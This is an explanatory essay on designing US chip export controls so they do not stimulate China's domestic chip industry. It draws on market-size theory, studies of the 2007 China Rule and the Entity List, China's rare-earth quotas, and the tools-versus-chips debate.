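# How to design chip export controls so that they do not build up the target country's own industry

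## How can an export ban enlarge the market for a rival's own chipmakers?

An export control is a government rule that bars firms from selling certain goods to certain foreign buyers, or requires them to get a license first. Since 2019 the United States, joined by the Netherlands and Japan, has used such rules to keep China from buying the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the American rules. Since October 2022 these rules have centered on AI chips, which are processors built to train or run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs about half of the AI chips sold worldwide. The Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei designs the Ascend series, the best-known Chinese AI chips.

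*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three aims of the October 2022 rules: to hold back Chinese AI by cutting off high-end chips, to stop China from making such chips itself, and to stop it from building the machines that make them. These aims can conflict. A Chinese cloud company that can no longer buy from Nvidia still needs chips, and it will probably order them from Huawei or one of Huawei's smaller domestic rivals. Those firms then have new revenue and a reason to spend it on better chips. Research that firms undertake because a restriction changed their incentives is called induced innovation. How much of it a ban causes depends on what else the ban cuts off.

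### From design to finished chip

Making a chip starts with designing it. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, names Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei among the designers. They use specialized software from suppliers such as Cadence and Synopsys. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, lists this software as a chokepoint, meaning a link in the supply chain with so few suppliers that denying access to it stops or slows everything after it.

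Most chip designers own no factory and send their blueprints to a contract manufacturer. For AI chips, that is nearly always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which Epoch AI estimates has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, earned 5.4% of world revenue from all contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 72.5% for TSMC, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce reported by 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*.

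A chip factory turns a thin disk of silicon into chips in hundreds of steps, on dozens of different machines. These chipmaking tools account for 70 to 80% of the $10 billion to $20 billion that a new factory costs, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The hardest step for a newcomer to master is lithography, which prints the circuit patterns with light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns, and one can cost nearly $400 million. China has never received an EUV machine, and its factories rely on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, many of them also from ASML.

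An AI chip has stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside its processor. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory, and TSMC then joins it and the processor in one package. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts memory at about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading American AI chips by the end of 2025. China bought a great deal of HBM before new American rules closed off the trade. Samsung alone shipped Chinese customers an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, in December 2024.

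Chip output can grow only as fast as the supply of its scarcest input. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 the four largest American designers used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. So a Chinese firm with a good design and a working factory could still produce few chips because it couldn't get enough memory.

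### Market size and research

Acemoglu and Linn's *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), a study of the American drug industry, is the standard modern account of how a larger market attracts more research. They trace the idea to the economist Jacob Schmookler, who titled two chapters of a 1966 book "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market."

In their model, one firm owns the best product in each line of drugs. Anyone may spend money on research to overtake it, and each dollar brings a fixed rate of success, which we can write as *d*. The owner of the best product sets its price just low enough that customers do not go back to the second-best, so its profit is a fixed share of total sales. It keeps that profit until somebody overtakes it. Firms go on adding research until the last dollar only just pays for itself. If the leader's annual profit is *P* and the interest rate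 is *r*, total research spending comes out at

*research = P − r/d*, or zero if that is negative.

A larger market raises *P*, which leads to more research (the market-size effect). Research also depends on *d*, which falls when research succeeds less often. As *d* falls, *r/d* grows, and once *r/d* exceeds *P*, nobody does research in that line. An export ban on chips raises *P* because it gives Chinese firms more customers, while a ban on the tools and know-how those firms need lowers *d*.

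It is hard to test whether a larger market leads to more innovation, because a good product also creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn got around this by using demographic change. As the American baby boomers aged, the market for drugs taken by the middle-aged grew and the market for young people's drugs shrank, for reasons unrelated to the drugs themselves. A 1% increase in the potential market, meaning the market predicted from the number and income of people in each age group, was associated with about 4% more new nongeneric drugs. It was also associated with about 4% more actual sales, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to actual sales. Research also seemed to respond to market changes that firms anticipated 10 to 20 years ahead, so the expected market is what counts.

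An export ban creates no new customers, but it removes a seller, which has much the same effect for a Chinese chip firm. It also makes the market easier to enter. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, a newcomer has to beat the best product on sale. While Nvidia sells freely, that product is Nvidia's. After a ban it is the best Chinese chip, which is much easier to beat, so firms that could never have overtaken Nvidia have a realistic target. However, Acemoglu and Linn studied drug markets that shifted gradually over 30 years, and the drug companies were not losing access to laboratory equipment, as chipmakers can lose access to their tools under export controls. The effect should run in the same direction for chips, but its size may differ.

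*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a very preliminary draft by Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), applies the same reasoning to the American controls. Chinese suppliers may pick up the customers that American suppliers lose, but Chinese firms may also lose the knowledge that used to reach them along with American goods. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and no single study has settled it.

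### A worked example

Suppose the Chinese market for AI chips is worth $10 billion a year and sellers earn a 20% margin, so whoever serves it makes $2 billion a year in profit. A Chinese firm is considering a new chip. The research would cost $0.5 billion a year and have a 50% chance of success.

As long as imports hold 90% of the market, success would bring the firm only the remaining 10%, or $0.2 billion a year. With a 50% chance of failure, its expected gain is $0.1 billion, so spending five times that on the research would make no sense.

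Now suppose a foreign government bans chip exports to the firm's country. Success would then bring in the whole $2 billion. With a one-in-two chance of success, the expected revenue is $1 billion, twice the cost of the research, so the firm goes ahead even though its engineers are no better than they were before the ban.

But if the same government also denies the firm the tools it needs, and this cuts the chance of success to 20%, the firm can expect only $0.4 billion a year. That is less than the cost, so the firm drops the project again.

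| Situation | Share of market open to the firm | Chance of success | Expected profit per year | Worth $0.5 billion a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 10% | 50% | $0.1 billion | No |
| Ban on chips only | 100% | 50% | $1 billion | Yes |
| Ban on chips and tools | 100% | 20% | $0.4 billion | No |
| Ban on tools only | 10% | 20% | $0.04 billion | No |

Export controls can therefore both encourage and discourage a rival's chipmakers, and their design determines which effect is stronger. With these numbers, the project is profitable whenever the open share of the market, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds 25%. Combining a chip ban with weak tool controls can therefore be worse than either measure suggests on its own. If the tool controls were leaky and cut the chance of success only to 30%, the firm could still expect $0.6 billion and would go ahead with a project that would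 not have existed without the chip ban.

The Chinese firm's decision also depends on how much of the market the ban leaves open. If foreign firms could still supply 60% of the market with weaker chips, the Chinese firm would expect only $0.4 billion even with good tools, and would stay out. Proposals to keep older chips on sale are based on this reasoning.

The example assumes that a firm with a working chip can make enough of them to fill the market, which favors the market-size effect. A supply-constrained firm already sells every chip it can make, so shutting out its foreign competitors doesn't increase the number it sells, though it may let the firm charge more. The example also assumes that the Chinese firm pays for all its own research, which understates its incentive to invest. If Beijing covered $0.15 billion of the yearly cost, the project with poor tools would pay after all.

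Export controls on chipmaking tools lower a Chinese chip designer's chance of success, but they also enlarge the market for Chinese toolmakers, which matters a good deal for the choice between controlling chips and controlling tools. A Chinese factory that cannot buy an American etching machine becomes a possible customer for a Chinese one. Whether Chinese toolmakers can take advantage of this depends on their own chance of success, and for something like an EUV machine that chance may be very low for a long time.

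### The Chinese market in 2026

Something like the shift in the example has happened. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). Huang was campaigning to sell in China, so his figure may not be reliable. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of shipments was 34% and Huawei's was 28%, according to data from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips, down 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC follows shipped more than the year before.

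These figures show import substitution, the replacement of foreign goods with domestic ones. They are weaker evidence that the ban contributed to it, because Beijing was encouraging buyers to choose domestic chips by the time Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its better ones, the H200. They also count chips without regard to how powerful each one is. IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 34%, or whether they included its newest chips, as 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out. Sales of the H200 had barely begun. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that "very few" had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

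### What a ban denies in the meantime

A ban may still be justified even if it sets off research in China that would not otherwise have happened. Policymakers have to weigh the gain to China's industry against the computing power the country goes without while that research is under way.

The shortfall is large, though estimates of it differ. IAPS expects China to make only 1 to 2% as many AI chips in 2026 as American companies do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone sold roughly 6% of the chips sold by the leading designers in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the IAPS figure. The difference may be partly because Huawei had some of its chips made outside China. According to CSIS, Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million processor pieces for its Ascend line.

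Smuggling replaces some of the chips that a ban blocks. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, China had smuggled in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Smuggled chips give China some of the computing power the ban was meant to deny it, but they also take orders away from Huawei.

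An export ban also denies China chips immediately, whereas research pays off late, if at all. Epoch AI found that a leading AI chip is typically used to train the most advanced models for about four years after its release, so a chip that China cannot buy today would have done its most valuable work by around 2030. ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion to bring EUV lithography to market. China may well need less time because it knows the technology works, but it is unlikely to develop it quickly.

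IAPS concludes that the tool controls are highly effective. CSIS regards chip controls in general as a short-term palliative, because Chinese firms will sell products that are nearly as good, win market share, and put the revenue into developing their next products. Both could be right, because much of their disagreement is about which years matter most. Accepting a stronger Chinese chip industry in the late 2030s in exchange for a weaker one now makes sense if the next few years of AI will decide a great deal, but not if the contest will last several decades.

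An export ban also shrinks the seller's market. CSIS warns that American and allied firms lose Chinese revenue that would have paid for their own research. This is a serious worry for chipmaking tools but has lately been less of one for AI chips, because buyers elsewhere want more chips than they can get, and Nvidia can usually sell them the chips it does not sell in China.

### The main controls, 2019 to 2026

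- 2019: The Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China.
- May 2019 to 2020: BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, its register of foreign organizations that American firms may not supply without a license. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools, which closed TSMC to it. SMIC joined the list the same year.
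- October 2022: BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to the whole of China, along with a much wider range of chipmaking tools.
- October 2023: BIS tightened the rules and caught the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits.
- December 2024: BIS tightened them again and restricted sales of HBM.
- April to July 2025: Washington halted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
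- December 2025: President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China.
- August 2026: The first H200s arrived, under import licenses that China granted case by case, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
- November 17, 2026: Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping these chips to China, after licensed sales of $2.4 billion in the third quarter, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports.
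- November 19, 2026: A new BIS rule took effect that requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers anywhere in the world if they rent out significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It also extended license requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

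## Have export controls made Chinese firms innovate more?

Huawei's research and development (R&D) spending grew more slowly after BIS put the company on the Entity List in 2019 than it had before. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) reports that it grew by 70% in the three years up to 2018 and by 59% in the next four, from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion yuan in 2022. Both supporters and critics of export controls could use these figures, because nobody knows what Huawei would have spent if the US had not restricted it.

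Economists try to answer this by comparing how firms affected by a control changed with how similar, unaffected firms changed. Several teams have done this for American controls on China, and their results conflict, in large part because they chose different firms. A Chinese company that loses an imported machine is in a very different position from one that could make a replacement.

### The 2007 China Rule

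The best evidence comes from the China Military Catch-All Rule, or China Rule, which BIS issued in June 2007, long before the chip controls. It covered civilian goods that also have military uses, and it required American exporters to get a license if they knew, or should have known, that their goods were going to a military user in China. Smaller exporters found it hard to work out which Chinese customers had ties to the military, and many avoided any sale that might violate the rule.

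*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares firms that imported goods on BIS's final control list with firms that imported goods BIS had proposed to control but then dropped. The draft list of July 2006 named 77 product codes from the international customs classification. After complaints from the public, BIS reviewed how useful each product was to a military, how much of it the United States exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere, then dropped 18 codes and kept 59. The controlled goods included jet engines, computer-controlled lathes, lasers and instruments for testing chips. The dropped goods included textile machines, gear-cutting machines, multimeters and optical instruments for inspecting chips. The two sets of goods are similar enough that the comparison should be fair.

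Liu and colleagues followed about 10,400 Chinese manufacturers from 2000 to 2013, using customs records, official business surveys and patent applications. One group had imported at least one of the 59 controlled products before 2007, and the comparison group had imported only dropped products. They measured how much each group changed after 2007 and attributed the difference to the rule. For example, if patents had risen by 8 per 100 firms in the first group and by 5 in the comparison group, they would have attributed 3 of the 8 to the rule. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule, as their R&D and patenting did before 2007.

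The rule worked, in the sense that the goods stopped coming. Imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Imports of the same goods from the whole world fell by 55.4%, because firms did not make up the loss by buying more from other countries. The firms then did more research, and so, by one measure, did Chinese companies that supplied them with goods of the controlled kinds:

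| Change after 2007, relative to comparison firms | Importers of controlled goods | Their Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | +49.1% | No clear change |
| All patent applications | +41.3% | No clear change |
| Patents related to controlled goods | +65.1% | +361% |
| Other patents | +41.6% | No clear change |
| Active inventors | +30.4% | Slight rise |

The importers' research went well beyond the goods they had lost, which suggests that many redesigned their products or methods to manage without the missing parts rather than simply trying to copy them. Private firms drove the increase, and firms that had never done R&D responded about as strongly in their research as those that had. The suppliers' additional patents, by contrast, were nearly all in the controlled fields, as one would expect if they saw a chance to take over an American firm's customers.

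### How large was the effect?

The percentages in the table are hard to interpret because most of the importers started from zero. Before 2007, only 32% reported any R&D, and only 12% filed a patent in a given year, so the average percentage increase depends heavily on how the researcher's formula handles zeros. The share of firms doing any research is easier to interpret. It rose by 3.6 percentage points, which means that in a given year the rule led roughly one importer in 28 to do research when it would otherwise have done none. This effect is real, but much less dramatic than an increase of half in R&D spending.

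The suppliers' 361% increase needs even more care, because it starts from almost nothing. In a given year before the rule, about 2% of them applied for a patent related to the controlled goods. The increase amounts to about seven more applications a year for every 100 suppliers, or about 95 a year across all 1,321 suppliers in the study. This doesn't mean that China's technological ability quadrupled, though the increase may still matter, since a handful of good patents can be worth more than thousands of bad ones.

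Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis in two other ways. When they paired each importer with a very similar comparison firm, the patent results held, but the rise in R&D was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This may be partly because 83% of the paired firms were already doing research, which left few that could start. When they compared the importers with a weighted mix of firms that had closely tracked them before 2007, the rise in R&D spending remained, but the rise in total patents did not. Only the increase in patents related to controlled goods appeared in every version, so it is the most reliable finding. It does not seem to come from copying foreign inventions, because the number of patents that examiners later granted also rose.

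A boom in electronics patenting could also explain part of the result. Hayakawa and Yang point out that Chinese makers of computers and telecommunications equipment patented unusually heavily between 2007 and 2011, often for strategic reasons. Electrical equipment was one of the two largest categories among the controlled goods but not among the dropped ones, so the boom would have raised patenting more among importers of controlled goods than in the comparison group. However, patents still rose in the paired comparison, which lets each industry follow its own trend.

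The evidence on suppliers is weaker. Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from tax invoices, which are available only from 2014, and had to assume that the same links existed in earlier years. If a company learned to make lathes after 2007, patented its improvements and had won an importer's business by 2014, they would count it as that importer's supplier all along. The sample therefore probably contains too many companies that replaced American goods and too few that tried and failed. The suppliers' R&D spending also did not clearly rise, which is odd if they had begun a serious research effort.

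The importers' sales still ended up 3.4% lower than they would have been without the controls, and their capital 5.7% lower, so the additional research did not make up for their losses. Liu and colleagues leave open whether it led to better technology or higher productivity. One of them, Jaya Wen, has since warned policymakers in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) that controls can bring about the breakthroughs they are meant to prevent. Liu and colleagues' study gives good reason to think that controls lead to more patents in the controlled fields, but it did not measure whether any of those patents were breakthroughs.

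### Firms on the Entity List

The China Rule restricted particular goods, while the Entity List restricts particular firms. For most of the Chinese firms on the list, BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial. Washington used the list sparingly until 2018 and has since added more than a thousand Chinese names.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), found that listing a firm made it less innovative. The study matched each firm that BIS listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had a similar patent history. After listing, a firm applied for 9.9% fewer patents. The fall was 14.0% when the study gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, so the quality of the patents seems to have declined too.

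This decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed firms without American partners did not patent less, and by one measure they patented more. Firms that already held many patents also suffered less. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from the loss of knowledge, which in Acemoglu and Linn's model is a fall in *d*, the success rate of research.

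Other researchers have found the opposite. In *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025) studied companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. They found that companies placed on the Entity List increased both their R&D and their patent applications, especially where competition was intense. In a preliminary draft on supply chains, unrelated to the China Rule study, Liu, Ruan and Zheng also found more patents among firms on the Entity List. Shen and colleagues and Anwar and colleagues had reported the same in earlier studies.

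Hayakawa and Yang have a good explanation for part of this disagreement. Several of the positive studies measured R&D as a share of a firm's assets, and that share rises if the firm shrinks while its research budget stays the same. Using data for 2015 to 2022, Hayakawa and Yang found that listing reduced firms' total assets and had no clear effect on their R&D spending. *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D*, the version published in *Economics & Politics* in July 2026, has the same result.

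Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that listing cut a firm's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its total assets by 36% on average. If a firm shrank by these amounts and kept its R&D budget the same, its R&D spending would rise by 56% as a share of assets and more than double as a share of revenue, even though it did no more research.

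These losses may be somewhat overstated. Albertson and colleagues had enough financial data for only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese firms, and they could not see whether a listed firm had moved some of its business to a new company under another name. On the other hand, they included only firms still reporting results three years after listing, so they would have missed any that went bankrupt quickly. The firms they did include were no closer to insolvency than before.

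Shrinking firms cannot explain all of the positive findings, because some of those studies counted patents, and a fall in a company's assets does not raise its patent count. The results may also depend on which patents a study counts. A firm that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to pay for patents abroad, and Cao and colleagues found a marked fall in international applications. In China, listed firms may have more reason to file patents. Hayakawa and Yang found that Beijing gave more subsidies to the listed firms that faced a presumption of denial, and a subsidized firm has good reason to look inventive. On the present evidence, listing probably does not make the average firm much more innovative, and it harms firms that relied on American partners.

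### Who gains the customers?

The market-size effect helps explain why listed firms did not do better, since a firm that has lost 58% of its revenue has a smaller market to do research for. Huawei lost access to Google's services and TSMC's factories when it was trying to sell phones worldwide, but its Chinese suppliers gained a large customer that could no longer buy American products.

American tariffs offer a separate test because they shrink the market for Chinese goods without changing Chinese firms' access to American inputs. *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese firms more exposed to the tariffs filed fewer patents and moved away from the subjects that American firms were patenting. So Chinese firms seem to respond to the size of their market as Acemoglu and Linn's drug companies did, and a control that takes customers away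 from a firm should discourage its research.

The results for the firms one step up the supply chain are much more consistent:

- Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that the Chinese suppliers of listed firms earned higher profits, and that firms in the suppliers' industries spent more on R&D and filed more patents. Investors seem to have expected as much. Around the announcement of a listing, the shares of Chinese suppliers did better than the market as a whole would predict, and those of American suppliers did worse.
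- Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields whose inventions the sanctioned fields had been using, and a fall in the fields that built on the sanctioned ones.
- Han, Jiang and Mei found that sanctioned firms and their downstream partners lost profits and innovated less, while firms upstream became more productive and did more original research.

These results fit the jump in patents among suppliers after the 2007 rule. The four results do not all measure the same thing, because Cao and colleagues and Han and colleagues traced links between fields through patent citations, and one field can cite another without buying anything from it. But the results come from quite different data and support much the same conclusion. If controls strengthen Chinese technology, they probably do so mostly through companies that the US government did not name.

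An official who judges a listing by its effect on the target may therefore count it as a success and overlook the gains to other firms. Huawei or SMIC may be visibly worse off, while the gains are spread over hundreds of smaller firms making parts, materials and machines, and take longer to appear.

### China's rare-earth quotas

In 2010 China itself restricted exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, catalysts, batteries and electronics. It mined about 98% of the world's supply. In July it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. In September, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats, it reportedly halted shipments to Japan. Prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level. China ended the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

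Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied how manufacturers in other countries reacted when China restricted rare earth exports in 2010. They scored each industry by how much rare earth it needed and how hard those metals were to replace, then used a language model to identify patents for using less rare earth, or none. Outside China, an industry with a score one standard deviation higher had 7.4% more of these patents after 2010. There was no clear increase inside China, where the metals remained plentiful.

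Outside China, exports from the exposed industries even grew faster than those from other industries, by 0.35 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of exposure. The effects were strongest in Europe and Japan. So if China kept the metals at home in the hope of attracting those industries, the policy did not succeed.

This incentive differs from the market-size effect because it acts on the firms that use the scarce good. Suppose a motor company spends $1 on rare-earth magnets for every $100 of motors it sells. An invention that halves its use of magnets saves it 50 cents. If the price of magnets rises tenfold, the same invention saves $5, and research that wasn't worthwhile before becomes worth doing. The effect is strongest when there is no good substitute, because a company that can easily switch to another material has little need of an invention.

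New suppliers were much slower to respond than users. The Australian company Lynas began producing in Malaysia in 2013, under plans made before the crisis. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened in 2015, soon closed because its owner was bankrupt, and resumed work only in 2018. The new mines produced less than planned. The surge in patents also faded after 2015, once cheap Chinese metal was available again. Fifteen years after the first shock, the rest of the world used rare earths more efficiently but still depended on China, which handles about 90% of the world's processing and imposed new restrictions in April 2025 in response to American tariffs.

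The comparison with AI chips has limits. Rare earths are often a tiny part of a product's cost, so a carmaker could pay ten times the old price while its engineers looked for an alternative. An AI company spends a large part of its budget on chips, and a ban may leave it unable to buy enough of them at any price. The quotas also affected the richest industrial countries at the same time, and companies including Toyota, Tesla, Hitachi and Philips looked for ways around them. China has many engineers, but it has to do more of the work of finding alternatives on its own.

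### What the findings imply for chip controls

Most of this evidence predates the main chip controls. The data on the China Rule end in 2013, and Hayakawa and Yang's data end in 2022, the year the United States first restricted AI chip exports to all of China. The studies can still indicate which features of a control make a strong response more or less likely.

One of these is the type of product. The China Rule covered goods such as lathes, bearings and measuring instruments, where a Chinese manufacturer could probably sell a mediocre version and improve it year by year. AI chips are similar. A chip with half the performance of Nvidia's best is still worth buying if Nvidia's is not for sale, and the revenue can pay for developing the next one. A lithography machine that cannot print fine enough patterns is much less useful. The China Rule is therefore a better guide to finished chips and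 simple tools than to the machines that are hardest to build. Even suppliers with a proven method and very high prices may need many years to start producing, as the slow opening of new rare-earth mines shows.

Export controls leave an opening for Chinese suppliers when other countries don't replace the American exports. Other countries did not replace them in 2007, perhaps because BIS had already dropped some of the goods that China could easily get elsewhere. After recent controls on the chip industry, they sometimes have. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, found that American restrictions on semiconductor products were followed by higher exports of chipmaking tools from the European Union, Japan and Singapore.

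When foreign rivals take over the sales that a control blocks, Chinese toolmakers gain less, but the control also deprives China of less. Including allies in the control makes it more effective, but also leaves the whole Chinese market to any Chinese firm that can supply it. An agreement with allies is therefore most valuable for goods that Chinese firms are unlikely to make soon. For goods they could make within a few years, it may mainly help them do so sooner.

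Users will respond to almost any effective control. Chinese AI companies that cannot get enough chips have more to gain from software that needs fewer of them, just as carmakers did from motors that needed less rare earth, and changing the list of controlled products will not remove that incentive. Suppliers respond instead to an opening in the market, and policymakers have some influence over how large that opening is and how hard it is to fill.

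The World Bank results suggest that when American inventors stop working with a Chinese firm, the firm's research becomes less productive, but no Chinese competitor gains a customer. Limits on sharing know-how may therefore slow Chinese innovation while doing less to encourage it than limits on goods do. However, Cao and colleagues found that American firms with Chinese research partners also filed fewer patents once Washington had sanctioned firms in their field.

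## Should the controls fall on chips or on the tools that make them?

In early 2020, Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan, two researchers connected with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommended that the United States and its allies stop selling China advanced chipmaking tools but keep selling it chips. This was more than two years before the United States restricted AI chips across the whole of China. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020) warned that controlling chips without first controlling tools would push China to build its own factories and replace its imports. Two months later, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) set out the full case.

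### The case for controlling tools

Their argument starts from how few companies can make the best chips. In 2019, 94 chipmakers had or planned factories that could make transistors of 180 nanometers (the best available in 1999) or smaller. Only three had or planned factories for 7 nanometers or smaller. A leading factory has to sell a huge number of chips to pay for itself, so the market can support only a few. If Beijing subsidizes one in China, it will probably displace one in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States.

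Every such factory depends on imported tools. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90% of the world market for them, and China had about 2%. Khan and Flynn expected China to struggle to make its own, because the machines are extremely complex, the leading firms had decades of experience, and Chinese planners tended to spend money badly. China also lacked tool engineers. It had hired perhaps a thousand engineers from Taiwan to work on its chips, but Taiwan has no large tool industry to recruit from. Once the American, Japanese and Dutch governments imposed controls, it would be illegal for their tool experts to help China.

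If the three governments refused to sell chipmaking tools, China's advanced factories could not expand, and their existing machines would wear out. Chinese companies could still buy the best foreign chips for civilian use, so a Chinese chipmaker would have to compete with Nvidia and TSMC using worse equipment. This is the "ban on tools only" case in the earlier worked example, where the Chinese firm's expected profit was lowest. China would therefore have little commercial reason to try to make advanced chips. The United States could then refuse chips to the Chinese military and surveillance agencies, and the refusal would hurt them because they would have no other supplier.

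The commercial incentive probably matters less than this argument implies, judging by Khan and Flynn's own figures. China's share of world chipmaking capacity rose from 8% in 2007 to 15% by about 2020, when it could buy nearly any chip it wanted. The government planned to spend $150 billion on the industry over ten years, and subsidies to SMIC from 2014 to 2018 exceeded 40% of its revenue, compared with 1 to 3% for Intel, TSMC and Samsung. Beijing also wanted a chip industry for political reasons, and continued chip sales would not have changed its mind. Under Khan and Flynn's plan, the tool ban would therefore do more than the chip sales to hold back China's industry, while the sales would keep private investors from adding to the state's spending.

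The plan also has an obvious drawback: China gets the chips. Flynn found this acceptable in 2020 because he thought rules about who could use a chip, and for what, would be enough to keep it out of weapons. Such rules are hard to enforce when a civilian data center can rent its computing power to anyone. They also don't stop a Chinese company from training a very capable AI model for ordinary business purposes, which the US government had decided was a threat by October 2022. Denying China computing power therefore requires controls on chips too, and these make strict tool controls all the more important.

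Nobody has tried Khan and Flynn's combination. The 2022 rules restricted chips and tools together, and the tool controls had gaps. (Whether the tools should have come first is a separate question about timing.)

### The TaihuLight supercomputer

Flynn's main example of chip controls helping the target country's industry is the Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer in the Chinese city of Wuxi. In his account, American export controls stopped Intel from shipping its Xeon processors for the machine in 2016. China used its own SW26010 processor instead, and less than a year and a half later TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world, and it stayed so for two years. The Chinese processor industry gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel would otherwise have earned.

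The date of the block is wrong. The article that Flynn cites on Intel's lost sales appeared in April 2015, and TaihuLight reached the top of the world ranking in June 2016. That 14-month gap fits his "less than a year and a half" only if the block came in 2015. The Intel chips were also meant for a different computer, Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, which was then the world's fastest and due for an upgrade.

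The American block also did not cause China to invent the SW26010. Designing a processor and building a supercomputer around it takes years, and an earlier Sunway machine had run entirely on Chinese processors in 2011. At most, the block could have increased official enthusiasm for TaihuLight, a project already well under way.

Tianhe-2 is better evidence for Flynn's point, because it was a case of import substitution in response to a control. Its engineers could no longer upgrade its Intel accelerators, so they replaced them with a Chinese design, the Matrix-2000, and by 2018 the machine ran at nearly twice its original speed. However, a supercomputer is a single government-funded project, and TaihuLight needed only about 41,000 processors. Huawei shipped 14 times that many AI chips in the first half of 2026, to customers who could compare them with Nvidia's.

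Flynn found one source that named SMIC as the manufacturer of the SW26010 processor, though he acknowledged that this was uncertain. SMIC had been importing American tools under a program that exempted approved Chinese factories from the normal license review. If SMIC did make it, the United States refused China one processor while letting it buy the equipment to make another.

### What makes a good chokepoint?

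Controls on tools can backfire just as controls on chips can, so the choice of tool matters. A product makes a good chokepoint if it has four properties:

- Few suppliers make it, so a small number of governments can cut it off.
- A newcomer would need many years to replicate it.
- A newcomer that succeeded would have few customers.
- It has little use outside advanced chips, so a ban does not disturb other trade or give a newcomer easier products to start with.

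The second property weakens the market-size effect directly. At 8% interest, $1 of profit earned in 17 years, the time ASML took to develop EUV, is worth about 27 cents today, compared with 79 cents for $1 earned in three years. Private investors will usually prefer the project that pays off sooner, though a government may not care.

| Product | Foreign suppliers | Time to replicate | Market for a Chinese newcomer | Use outside advanced chips |
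|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | One | Very long | Small | Very little |
| Immersion DUV machines | Two | Long | Large | Considerable |
| Ordinary etching and deposition tools | Many | Short | Large | Nearly all chips |
| The hardest tool components | Few | Often long | Small | Varies |
| Design software | Few | Moderate | Moderate | Nearly all chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three | Moderate | Large | Some |

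The entries for time and market size are judgments, and people in the industry would dispute some of them. EUV machines are the clearest case. In 2020 ASML made only a few dozen, at $116 million each according to Flynn, and could not keep up with orders. A Chinese company that managed to build one would have only a handful of factories to sell it to.

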